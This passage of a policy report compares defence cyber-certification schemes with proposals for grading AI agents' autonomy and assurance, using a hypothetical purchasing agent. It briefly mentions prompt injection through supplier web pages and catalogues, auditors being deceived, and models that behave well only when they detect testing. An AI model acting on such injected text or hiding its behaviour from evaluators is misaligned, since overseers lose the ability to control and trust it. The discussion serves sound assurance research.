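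This was the second time the Pentagon had stopped the scheme. According to an earlier GAO review, the department announced that it was suspending its first pilot when it redesigned CMMC in 2021. Each stop makes it riskier to invest in outside assessment, because hardly anyone will pay for a certificate that no buyer requires. DefenseScoop reported that contractors had been "hustling" to get assessments when news of the second stop came. The Cyber AB warned that its assessors, trainers and consultants would probably not survive another long wait while the Pentagon rewrote its rules.

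The suspension may also be unlawful. Lawfare, a legal affairs outlet, published an argument that the memos changed a binding regulation without the required public comment period.

### What the review had produced by October

The Pentagon gave a task force 60 days to review the whole scheme. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026) reports that its members came from offices including acquisition, intelligence and legal affairs, and from the Small Business Administration and the White House. Davies wouldn't name the members, but she promised to make their report public.

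The request for comments drew more than 1,100 responses and over 10,000 pages of documents. Davies said in September that people were reading all of it without AI, and that more than half of the respondents supported the pause (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). Respondents also complained that the Pentagon labels its controlled information inconsistently. That label largely determines a contractor's level, so an official who applies it carelessly can raise a firm's requirements from 15 to 110.

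In late October the task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Hive Systems lists the main options:

- clearer labels on controlled information, and clearer rules about which systems need protection
- more consistent guidance for assessors
- credit for work that a contractor has already done under other security standards
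- different deadlines for closing some gaps
- a move to the latest revision of the NIST requirements
- possibly, a narrower restart of Phase II.

At the end of October the Pentagon had approved none of these and had set no date for outside assessments to resume.

### Certificates go out of date

Davies also objected that CMMC checks a contractor only at a single moment, while attackers keep changing their methods. "Compliance doesn't equal security," she said. The Cyber AB has found it difficult to stay compliant since its own inspection. Staff can add a device or cloud service that opens an unmonitored route to controlled information, tire of reviewing logs every week, or forget to update the network diagrams.

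The rules can discourage improvements. After a significant change to a certified network, the contractor has to pay for another complete assessment, even if its certificate has two years left. A firm with an old, insecure system therefore has a reason to delay replacing it. The Cyber AB proposes "delta" assessments, in which the assessor checks only what has changed, and lighter assessments for firms that monitor their controls continuously.

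AI agents would make this problem much worse, because a supplier might change its purchasing agent's model, tools or instructions several times a year. Requiring a full reassessment after each change would tempt the supplier to skip useful updates or insist that they weren't significant. But if changes never required one, the certificate would soon describe an agent the supplier no longer uses.

The requirements also go out of date. NIST revised them in May 2024, but CMMC still uses the previous version, from 2020. The accreditation and training bodies told GAO that they could need up to a year to update courses and exams after the Pentagon changes its rules.

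Suspending outside assessment fixed none of these problems. Level 2 self-assessments are just as infrequent, so the Pentagon still gets a snapshot, but from a less independent source.

### Do certified firms suffer fewer breaches?

The Cyber AB defends outside assessment mostly by ruling out the alternatives. It argues that the Pentagon can't stop buying from industry, so it has to rely on self-assessment, government inspection or third parties. It says self-assessment has already failed and the government can't build a large enough inspection force. Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, also defended the scheme in *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* (2026), and thought this was the wrong time to loosen the standard. The Cyber AB asks that certificates firms have already paid for keep their value under any new rules.

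Contractors are less hostile to regulation than the suspension might suggest. In the CyberSheath survey, 90% wanted the law to set minimum security standards for their industry, and 77% thought the existing rules meaningfully improved national security.

This evidence supports the view that firms should be checked, and that outsiders check better than insiders, but it doesn't establish that the firms that pass are harder to break into. The Cyber AB insists that third-party certification works and points to about 2,000 certificates, but neither it nor GAO's review compares breaches at certified and uncertified firms. The Cyber AB also names the controls it believes reduce risk most, starting with multi-factor login, but doesn't measure their effect.

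The assessment is also incomplete. Davies complained that CMMC contains nothing about keeping a production line running through an attack. A contractor could have a perfect score and still be unable to make anything for a month. The Cyber AB agrees that Level 2 should cover industrial equipment where appropriate.

Even with breach data, it would be hard to tell whether certification helps. The first 2,000 firms got certificates before most contracts required them, so they probably had better security to begin with. They also keep better logs, so they would notice more of their breaches. Certified firms could easily report more breaches than uncertified firms while being safer.

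A more convincing test would be to hire penetration testers to attack random samples of certified and uncertified contractors and compare how often the attacks succeed. The Cyber AB has suggested bringing affordable penetration testing into CMMC, but to help firms find weaknesses, not to test the scheme. According to MeriTalk's *CMMC Pause Divides Cyber Experts on Compliance Future* (2026), experts disagree about whether the Pentagon should make limited changes to third-party assessment or shift towards measuring security outcomes. Without outcome data, it is difficult to know how much the current assessments improve security.

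### DCC's first year

The British scheme hasn't had a comparable crisis, but it has also demanded much less. On its first anniversary in May 2026, Defence Digital's *One Year of Defence Cyber Certification* (2026), a Ministry of Defence blog post, reported "rapid growth" and a "significant community" of certification bodies. The ministry gave no figures for certificates, assessors or applicants, so outsiders can't make the calculation for DCC that GAO's count made possible for CMMC.

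Lockheed Martin earned the first Level 3 certificate, which the ministry announced in July 2026, 14 months after the launch. In Defence Digital's *Building cyber resilience in the UK one step at a time* (2026), James Shortle, a security officer at the company, called finding a certification body "surprisingly easy" and praised the yes-or-no controls, which leave less room for interpretation than those in some other standards. But the company had trouble deciding which parts of a large multinational the certificate should cover. It also had to provide several pieces of evidence for each of more than 300 requirements, although the standard has only 143 controls.

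The ministry presented this as proof that companies "large and small" can get certified, but one of the world's largest defence contractors is a poor example of what small companies can do. Small firms might find Level 3 as expensive as small American firms find Level 2, although fewer of them are likely to need it.

The scheme is too young to judge on cost, capacity or fraud. No certificate is old enough to need renewal, and certification is still mostly voluntary. The first large test is the ministry's request that all industry partners reach Level 0 by 31 December 2026. This is a modest request because Level 0 has only three controls. The ministry has also asked subcontractors who need a higher level to reach it after that date, which should spread out the demand for certification. DCC's assessors will face a much harder test if the ministry starts to require Levels 1 and 2 widely, because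 each has more than a hundred controls.

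## How are levels of agent autonomy defined, and can they be measured?

Neither defence scheme records how much an agent may do on its own, so tying evidence to autonomy first requires a scale of autonomy. Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose one in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, with five levels named after the user's role in each.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues describe one imaginary agent at all five levels. Only the user's role changes from level to level. The agent has the same model, tools and computer each time, and the user requests the same report on how generative AI has affected the US economy.

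| Level | User's role | Who plans the work | How the user can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user | The agent acts only when the user asks or accepts its suggestion |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both | The user edits the plan and can take over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent, with the user's advice | The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
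| 4 | Approver | The agent | The user answers when the agent is stuck, needs a password or wants a consequential action signed off |
| 5 | Observer | The agent | The user can read the logs and press an emergency off switch |

The purchasing agent is harder to assign to a level than the table suggests. Under grant A, where it drafts orders, it is at Level 1 if the buyer requests each draft, and closer to Level 2 if it works through the stock list by itself while the buyer edits the results. Under grant B, it is at Level 4 if it picks the goods and the supplier, and the buyer only approves or rejects its choices.

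Under grant C, the agent sends orders up to £10,000 on its own. If it must ask about larger ones, the buyer is still an approver, even though most orders go out without approval. Grant D, the monthly budget, reaches Level 5 only if the firm gives up every way of redirecting the agent except the off switch, which few firms would do. If the agent must refer unusual contracts to the procurement director, grant D is at Level 4.

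B, C and D can all be Level 4, although B commits nothing without a signature and D can commit a month's budget. At Level 4 the user may specify in advance which actions need approval, and this list can be completely different for two agents. The scale grades how a person takes part and does not measure the authority delegated to the agent, so a buyer would also need to know the agent's spending limits and permissions.

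### Is autonomy a design choice?

Feng and colleagues expect developers to set an agent's autonomy level through constraints in the model and the user interface. If that choice is separate from capability, the level can't be inferred from a high benchmark score. Someone is also responsible for the level, because a supplier can't claim that its agent became more autonomous just because the model improved.

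A firm can always give a capable agent less autonomy than it could handle, as ExxonMobil does with its drilling-data agent. But declaring a weak agent Level 4 doesn't make it useful at that level, because it will keep getting stuck. Level 4 also requires the agent to recognise which actions are consequential enough to need a signature, which Feng and colleagues list among their unsolved problems. If the firm leaves that judgment to the agent, the agent's autonomy level depends partly on how good its judgment is.

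### Older and broader scales

The idea of levels comes from underwater robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people control remote vehicles and their mechanical arms, and set out a ten-step scale. At the bottom, the person does everything. Further up, the computer suggests options, then recommends one, then carries it out if the person approves. At the top, the computer decides everything and tells the person only if it decides to.

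Grant B matches the approval step, and grant C matches a higher step at which the computer acts and then reports. None of the supplier's four grants matches the step between these two, at which the computer acts unless the person vetoes it in time. Under such a grant, the purchasing agent could announce each order and send it an hour later if nobody objected.

The same level number means different things on different scales. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) compares several later scales. One grades human oversight and puts an agent whose actions a person must approve at Level 2, whereas Feng and colleagues put the role of approver at Level 4. Another grades agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, and its Level 4 means a day's work. A tender for "a Level 4 agent" would therefore need to name the scale.

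Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief written with the Ada Lovelace Institute, defines five levels to help decide who is liable when an agent causes harm. At Levels 1 and 2, liability stays largely with the user, and by Level 5 the developers and providers bear more of it. The levels also depend on how broad the agent's tasks are and which tools it can access. Giving the purchasing agent full web access could therefore count towards a higher level even if a buyer still signed every order.

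Kasirzadeh and Gabriel keep such things apart. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* they score an agent from 0 to 5 on each of four dimensions:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
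| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its environment with how much that environment matters. Goal complexity concerns how many subgoals the agent has to balance and order, and generality concerns the range of tasks it can handle. AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet get the same score for autonomy, so a scheme based on autonomy alone would require the same evidence for both, even though AlphaGo can only affect a board game.

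The efficacy score has no category for a purchasing agent that deals directly with suppliers. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish simulated environments, environments where the agent acts through people, and physical environments where it handles objects directly. Under grant A, the purchasing agent acts through a person. Under grant C, it deals with the supplier itself but never touches an object, so neither of the last two categories fits. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the scoring as initial guidance that needs refinement. A buyer who wanted a single assurance level would also have to decide how to combine the four scores into one.

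### The case against fixed levels

In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, a committee of independent advisers, told the Pentagon to abandon levels of autonomy. The board had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of levels and found them "not particularly helpful" to designers and in some ways harmful.

Its main objection was that one system can be at several levels at the same time. A drone's mission consists of many functions, and each can divide the work differently between the operator and the computer. The division also changes between take-off, the mission itself and landing. In one morning, the purchasing agent might reorder gloves on its own, wait for a signature on an order for steel plate and draft a contract that only the procurement director can send, so no single number would describe its autonomy.

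The board also thought that levels drew attention away from the people working with the machine. Programmers added the functions they needed to reach the next level and neglected the displays that would let operators confirm that the system was following their priorities. The resulting designs were brittle, and the armed forces had to assign extra staff to handle unexpected events.

The board blamed much of this on a misreading of Sheridan, who had wanted a vocabulary for describing who was doing what at a given moment. The armed forces had turned his levels into a development plan, with each level as a milestone. Sheridan later made the same complaint, saying that the levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation" (quoted in Canellas and Haga, 2020).

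The board wanted designers to examine each system's users, tasks and trade-offs instead of using levels. Designers would ask whom each function serves, from the vehicle's operator up to the mission commander, and how the work changes during a mission. They would also ask what the design gives up, such as the ability to handle surprises in return for better results in expected conditions.

Another objection is that levels don't identify who is responsible for the outcome. David Kaber of North Carolina State University discusses it in a paper summarised in EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. Interface tries to address it by proposing to allocate liability by level.

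Defenders of levels concede part of the board's argument. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, the human-factors researcher Endsley has designers choose a level for each function separately and allows a task's level to change as needs change. An earlier experiment by Endsley and Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), examined the idea that intermediate levels keep operators more involved, and therefore more aware of what is going on, than assigning each task entirely to the person or entirely to the machine.

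Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that without gradations, a regulator might apply one standard to every agent, which would be needlessly strict for some or dangerously lax for others.

The board's complaint about neglecting people applies less to Feng and colleagues' scale, which is defined by the user's role. Much of the board's other criticism concerned design, and an assurance scheme can classify agents without prescribing how to build them. But the board's first objection applies to assurance as much as to design. If the scheme grades the purchasing agent by its most autonomous function, the glove purchases determine the evidence required for the whole agent. If it grades each function separately, as Endsley's approach implies, the steel plate and the contracts get their own levels, but an agent with a dozen functions needs a dozen grades, and someone has to keep them current.

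### Measuring the help an agent needs

Feng and colleagues propose measuring autonomy with "assisted evaluation". Testers give the agent a set of tasks and choose a pass mark. The agent first works alone, and if it passes, it counts as Level 5. If it fails, the testers repeat the tasks with a helper who may do what a Level 4 user does, such as approve or reject actions. They add more help in each round until the agent passes, then use a record of the helper's involvement to assign the level.

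Suppose testers give the purchasing agent 200 buying tasks and set the pass mark at 90%, or 180 tasks:

| Round | Help available | Tasks completed correctly | Pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 148 (74%) | No |
| 2 | Approvals, rejections and passwords | 172 (86%) | No |
| 3 | The same, plus advice on suppliers and priorities | 186 (93%) | Yes |

The agent is rated Level 3. The same results would have put it at Level 4 with a pass mark of 85% and at Level 5 with a pass mark of 70%, so the level depends heavily on the pass mark chosen.

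The three rounds took 600 task runs, and testing an agent at Level 1 would take 1,000. To save money, Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the testers expect and then moving up or down. Testers who guessed Level 4 here would have needed only 400 runs.

The helper also affects the result. A buyer with twenty years' experience would rescue more tasks than a trainee. Feng and colleagues allow another AI agent to play the helper, which would be cheaper, but the result might not hold for the people who will work with the agent being tested. Their paper presents the procedure as a sketch and reports no trials of it.

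A more basic problem is that assisted evaluation measures the least help an agent needs, and a firm may give it much more help or much less. One supplier might run this agent under grant D and another might allow it only to draft orders, but both would get Level 3. If a new model completed 185 of the tasks alone, the agent would move to Level 5 even if nobody had changed its permissions. That is hard to reconcile with Feng and colleagues' own claim that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability.

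The test could still be useful to compare with the freedom the agent has been given. If an agent needs a user acting as a consultant to reach 90%, but its owner has made every user an observer, the owner has granted it too much freedom. The owner would need another way to determine how much freedom the agent has, however.

### Reading the code

One way is to look at how the developer set the agent up. Cihon and colleagues did this for ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source toolkit for making agents. They didn't run any of them. Three researchers read the code that connects each application's AI model to its tools and graded five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy:

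- **Actions:** whether the agent can only talk, use particular tools, or run any code it writes.
- **Environment:** whether it works under tight limits, in a sealed-off part of the computer, or with access to both the machine and the internet.
- **Orchestration:** whether the developer fixed the sequence of steps, or at least limited their number.
- **Human involvement:** whether the agent consults a person at every step, only about when to stop, or never.
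- **Observability:** whether users get a dashboard or explanation, only logs exist, or there is no record at all.

Many of the grades are each determined by a single setting. AutoGen, for example, has a setting for human input with the values "always", "terminate" and "never", which an inspector can look up in minutes.

Eight of the ten applications could run arbitrary code, and seven never consulted a person. Five could run arbitrary code in an unrestricted environment without ever consulting a person. All ten kept some record of what their agents did. Developers mostly used AutoGen's default settings for human oversight, so the people who design a popular toolkit may influence the autonomy of many agents that others build with it.

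The three researchers agreed fairly well overall, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed most about orchestration (0.67) and human involvement (0.65). They agreed least about actions (0.30), partly because developers add their own tools and other toolkits. This result is awkward for an assurance scheme, because what an agent can do is central to the authority it holds.

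Code inspection comes much closer than assisted evaluation to measuring the freedom an agent has been given. For the purchasing agent, an inspector could check that the program stops for approval before it sends an order. The inspector would also have to look at the payment system, because the £10,000 limit may be set there.

Code inspection can still mislead. An agent that talks to a person may direct several others that don't, so the code contains a human check even though most of the work goes unchecked. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools. They conclude that it may depend on which actions need approval. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as an easy first check but object that it misses how the user and the agent interact. For example, inspecting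 the code can reveal an approval step but not whether the buyer reads the order before approving it.

### Watching agents in use

Usage logs can capture some of that interaction. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses logs from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and from the service through which thousands of other organisations run agents on Anthropic's models. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. The service covers many more kinds of work, but there they could see only individual tool calls, such as a web search or an email, and couldn't join them into sessions. They had the model Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 of these calls, since privacy rules prevented people from reading the underlying data.

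In Claude Code, the researchers timed each turn from when the agent started work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The increase was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out. Anthropic infers that capability alone doesn't determine how long people let the agent work, which supports Feng and colleagues' claim.

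Time is a crude measure of autonomy, though. A faster model finishes the same work sooner and so appears less autonomous. The purchasing agent could also commit £10,000 in two seconds.

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but the user can turn this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

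Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may instead be taking on harder tasks, which need more correction. Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in the first, more reassuring explanation.

Claude Code also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification, which it did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product together determine autonomy in practice, so nobody can fully establish it before deployment.

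Of the tool calls from other organisations' agents, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way and 80% had at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though that is about 8,000 calls in the sample. A person was involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones.

These numbers could be too high or too low. The researchers checked Claude's classifications and found that it sometimes detected a person who wasn't there, so they treat the figures for human involvement as upper bounds. But a customer's staff might review the agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see them. Some of the riskiest calls were probably tests, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the financial trades in the data were real.

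Almost half of the calls were for software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few per cent. A later Anthropic study covered about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people up to April 2026, but these were again in Claude Code. Programmers can test an agent's work by running it, but a buyer may not learn that an agent chose the wrong bolts until somebody tries to fit them. Purchasing departments may therefore hand over control more slowly, or with less justification.

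The approval figures also show how an agent's autonomy can drift from its declared level. Claude Code's default setting makes the user an approver. A user who switches to automatic approval becomes almost an observer, though they can still interrupt. The developer hasn't changed the product, and an inspector who read its code would still find the approval step.

The same could happen to a purchasing agent that an assessor had examined under grant B. In March a buyer turns on automatic approval for repeat orders under £500. By June the buyer has raised the threshold to £5,000 because nothing has gone wrong, and by September automatic approval covers new suppliers as well. The agent is now operating much as it would under grant C, but its assurance still rests on evidence collected for grant B. The supplier's settings log would contain all three changes, but they might go unnoticed until the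 next assessment unless the scheme required somebody to check the log before then.

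## Which proposals and laws already link an agent's autonomy to evidence?

If a buyer keeps raising a purchasing agent's automatic-approval threshold, the agent ends up with more freedom than anyone assessed. To prevent this, a scheme would have to specify what puts an agent in a tier, what evidence the tier requires, who checks that evidence and what triggers a new check. Several proposals and laws cover some of these four points. Only the Agentic Trust Framework, a voluntary scheme, explicitly requires more evidence as an agent gets more freedom, and it leaves the checking to the company that runs the agent.

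### Certifying that an agent stays below a level

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang define five levels of autonomy and propose autonomy certificates, digital documents that would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would apply only to a particular model with a particular set of instructions and tools, in a particular environment.

To get a certificate, the developer gives a third party a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The idea comes from safety cases, which are similar arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The third party runs its own private tests, then either issues the certificate or asks the developer to revise the agent or the case. Feng and colleagues suggest that government bodies such as the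 UK AI Security Institute, nonprofits such as the testing organisation METR, or private companies could do this work. Other developers, and other agents, could read the certificate before dealing with the agent.

For the purchasing agent under grant B, the developer would claim Level 4. In the autonomy case, the developer would have to show that the agent always stops for a signature, even when the order is urgent or a supplier states on its web page that the buyer has already approved it.

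Passing those tests would show that the agent waits for approval, but not that its orders are good. An agent that recommended the same overpriced supplier every week could keep a Level 1 certificate as long as it left the decision to the buyer. The certificate sets a maximum level of autonomy for the agent and is not evidence of alignment. Feng and colleagues suggest that an autonomy case could support a safety case, for example by showing that a Level 3 agent will consult its user before it acts in high-stakes settings. That argument also requires evidence that the user gives good advice.

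Under Feng and colleagues' proposal, the autonomy case gets easier to make as the agent's autonomy increases, which is the reverse of what a cautious buyer would want. A Level 1 certificate is hard to earn because the developer must show that the agent never acts unless the user asks it to or accepts its suggestion. At Level 5 the developer has nothing to prove, since no agent can exceed the highest level. Feng and colleagues suggest testing the long-term planning of Level 4 and 5 agents more rigorously, but they don't make this a condition of the certificate.

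AI companies' safety frameworks often treat the ability to complete a task alone, such as earning money, as a warning sign. Feng and colleagues point out that by this test, a Level 5 agent that earns money looks more dangerous than a Level 4 agent that fails to. But if the Level 4 agent would succeed after one simple approval, the two carry similar risks. Feng and colleagues take this as a reason to record how much help an agent needs. The example also gives reason to doubt that a one-level difference on a certificate indicates much about risk.

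Any change to the agent's specifications or environment can invalidate the certificate, and the developer must then repeat the procedure, which is faster for minor changes. One example given is adding a tool that can edit a database. This rule is much stricter than an annual affirmation, and would cover a supplier swapping in a new model. It might not cover the buyer raising the approval threshold from £500 to £5,000, because the model, instructions and tools stay the same. To cover that change, the certificate would have to include the approval settings in its specifications.

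### Letting an agent earn more freedom

Some companies would rather promote an agent gradually, as they would a new employee. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) sets out four levels named after job grades, and an agent has to meet these conditions to move up:

| Level | What the agent may do | Time at the level below | Accuracy | Security tests | Who must approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
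| Intern | Read data and report | None | None | None listed | None listed |
| Junior | Recommend actions, and carry them out once a person approves | 2 weeks | None | Vulnerability assessment and configuration audit | Technical and business owners |
| Senior | Act within limits and notify people afterwards | 4 weeks | Over 95% | The same, plus penetration tests | The same, plus the security team |
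| Principal | Act alone within an approved domain | 8 weeks | Over 99% | The same, plus adversarial tests | The same, plus the risk committee |

An agent must pass five gates for each promotion: performance, security, business value, incident record and sign-off. Among other things, the performance gate requires the agent to be available more than 99% of the time for promotion to Junior, 99.5% for Senior and 99.9% for Principal. The incident gate allows no critical incidents at any level.

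In the framework's examples, which fit the purchasing agent well, preparing purchase orders is Junior work, reordering inventory is Senior work, and optimising a complex supply chain is Principal work. Grants A and B therefore count as Junior, grant C as Senior and grant D as Principal. An agent could go from reading stock records to spending a monthly budget in 14 weeks. However, the strength of the evidence from eight clean weeks depends on how many orders the agent handled.

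Higher levels require more evidence and stronger kinds of it, with penetration tests starting at Senior and adversarial tests at Principal. This order is questionable because, under grant C, a hidden instruction in a supplier's catalogue can already cost the firm money, yet adversarial testing isn't compulsory until the next promotion. However, the framework does require protection against such instructions, and a good penetration tester might try one anyway.

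A bigger problem with the accuracy figure is that the framework states the requirement as two different measurements. Its table of gates requires more than 95% accuracy for promotion to Senior, but its description of the Junior level requires people to have accepted more than 95% of the agent's recommendations. Suppose the agent makes 400 recommendations in four weeks and its buyers accept 388 of them, or 97%. If the buyers have stopped reading carefully and 40 of the accepted orders are wrong, the agent's accuracy is at most 90%, but it still meets the acceptance threshold. The Cloud Security Alliance lists approval fatigue among the main risks for Junior agents, and that fatigue would make this gate easier to pass. The incident gate has a similar weakness, because incidents that nobody notices aren't counted.

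The company that runs the agent makes every promotion decision. Its technical owner, security team, business owner and risk committee have different interests, so their approval is a better check than one manager's. But they all work for the firm that saves money if the agent needs less supervision, and the business-value gate requires a calculation of the return. No outsider has to look at the evidence. Companies that want outside certification are referred to MassiveScale.AI, which also offers training and help with implementation, and whose name is on the specification's repository.

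The framework's best feature is demotion. A Principal agent automatically loses its level after any significant incident, and the firm must be able to shut an agent down in under a second. By contrast, a CMMC contractor can keep its status for months after a control fails. However, the five gates do not cover changes to the agent. A supplier could replace the underlying model a week after promotion, and only the continuous monitoring might reveal that the new one behaves differently.

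The only published evidence that any of this works is one case from an unnamed healthcare IT team. After a near miss with an automated workflow that had too much access, the team ran a new agent at the Intern level for two weeks and then at the Junior level for four. People approved more than 95% of its recommendations without changes. The Cloud Security Alliance reports less risk and faster work but gives no incident figures. The case also ends before the agent acts without approval.

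### Grading the audit instead of the agent

The AI Assurance Levels, which researchers proposed in 2026, supply much of what the Agentic Trust Framework lacks. They grade how thoroughly an outside auditor examines a company that builds the most advanced AI models.

| Level | Length of audit | What the auditors can examine | What could still deceive or escape them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | A few weeks | Several versions of a model through its ordinary interface, and some internal information | Any deliberate concealment |
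| 2 (moderate) | Months | Some of the model's inner workings, sample logs, safety cases and staff | Sophisticated fraud, and problems outside the sample |
| 3 (high) | Several years | All models in full, and any system, process or decision at the company | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous | The same, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Unknown methods of evasion, or compromised hardware |

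At Level 1, the auditors mostly take the company's statements at face value. They might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At Level 2, they gather their own evidence, for example by repeating some of the company's internal tests and checking whether staff followed the release procedure. They can expose carelessness or cherry-picked results, but they still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. At Level 3, they can uncover most concealment. At Level 4, they assume that the company may be cheating and has the resources to do it well, as arms-control inspectors would.

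The proposal recommends Level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. That group could be defined as companies whose models came within three months of the state of the art during the previous year. Level 3 looks very difficult at present and Level 4 infeasible. By rough estimates, a Level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a Level 2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at higher levels several million dollars a year.

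These audit levels could easily be confused with autonomy levels. A Level 4 audit is the most thorough kind, whereas a Level 4 agent is one whose user only approves or rejects its actions. An auditor could examine a company at Level 1 even if its agents ran unsupervised. The audit levels also address deception by the company, but an honest company might still have a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

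An audit of this kind would give the parts supplier some information about the developer of the model inside its purchasing agent, but it would not cover the supplier's own spending limits or whether its buyers read what they sign. It also would not make sense for the supplier to commission one for the agent, since even the cheapest would cost about as much as a £200,000 monthly budget.

The proposal's rules for repeat checks would transfer more easily. Auditors would check slow-changing things such as governance once or twice a year, review new models and releases when they come out, and monitor fast-changing behaviour automatically. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on and lose its status if one of them changed materially. For the purchasing agent, that would mean a yearly check on who may sign orders, a review of each new model, and an automatic alert when somebody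 raises the approval threshold.

### Auditors under the White House accord

In September 2026, six companies promised the US government that they would hire outside auditors. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the commitments as voluntary. The accord's four layers are technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said boards would review the auditors' reports independently and called the accord "a start" (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*, 2026).

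The accord had no dates until December, when the White House published deadlines for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company must form an internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

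The auditors will therefore start work before the standards exist, and each company will write its own standards. Starting early lets auditors criticise drafts, but a company with weak standards could pass more easily than one with strict standards. The published deadlines also don't distinguish audits by depth or, as Stan notes, include a date by which the auditors must finish. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "police yourselves". That is slightly unfair because the auditors are outsiders, but each company will choose its own auditor and can leave the accord without breaking any law.

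### Extending CMMC to AI

American defence law relies less on voluntary compliance. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets US defence policy each year, and the fiscal 2026 version became law on 18 December 2025. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI systems it acquires, and to make contractors follow it. The framework must cover risks including poisoned training data, tampering, theft and insider threats.

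Section 1513 ties how strong the security must be to the harm that would result if someone stole the AI system or tampered with it. The most capable systems come first, and the strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of the government's national security systems. A model that only answers questions could therefore need the strictest security if a foreign government wanted to steal it, much more than a less capable agent that acts alone might need.

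Section 1513 also applies to fewer firms than CMMC does. It covers contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon. The parts supplier runs its purchasing agent for its own benefit, so the section wouldn't apply to that agent even if it ordered material for fighter jets.

Congress wanted the Pentagon to build the framework on existing schemes as far as feasible, and named CMMC as one of them. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) points out that Congress set no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. The only fixed date was 16 June 2026, when a status update to Congress was due, and the Pentagon doesn't have to publish that update. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) still treated the framework as future work in July. A review of how the Pentagon secures its own AI, under the neighbouring section 1512, was due on 31 August, according to the Washington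 Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

The Pentagon has suspended outside CMMC assessments, but section 1513 still requires it to write AI security rules. If it added those rules to CMMC as the program stood in late 2026, a contractor holding a model that foreign spies want would mostly vouch for its own security, because the Pentagon has also stopped requiring government assessments at Level 3.

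The Pentagon could instead wait for the CMMC task force to finish, or put the AI requirements directly into its contract rules. Changing the contract rules would be quicker, but someone would still have to check compliance. Crowell & Moring note that CMMC itself began with a provision in the NDAA for fiscal 2020. Congress passed that act in December 2019, and the first CMMC clauses took effect nearly six years later, in November 2025. At the same pace, AI security clauses would arrive in late 2031.

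The Pentagon may be slow to act on Section 1513, which requires it to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Basumallik and colleagues expect the Pentagon to favor speed. They quote a January 2026 memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth has also described barriers in testing and evaluation as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

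### Assessing the Pentagon's own models

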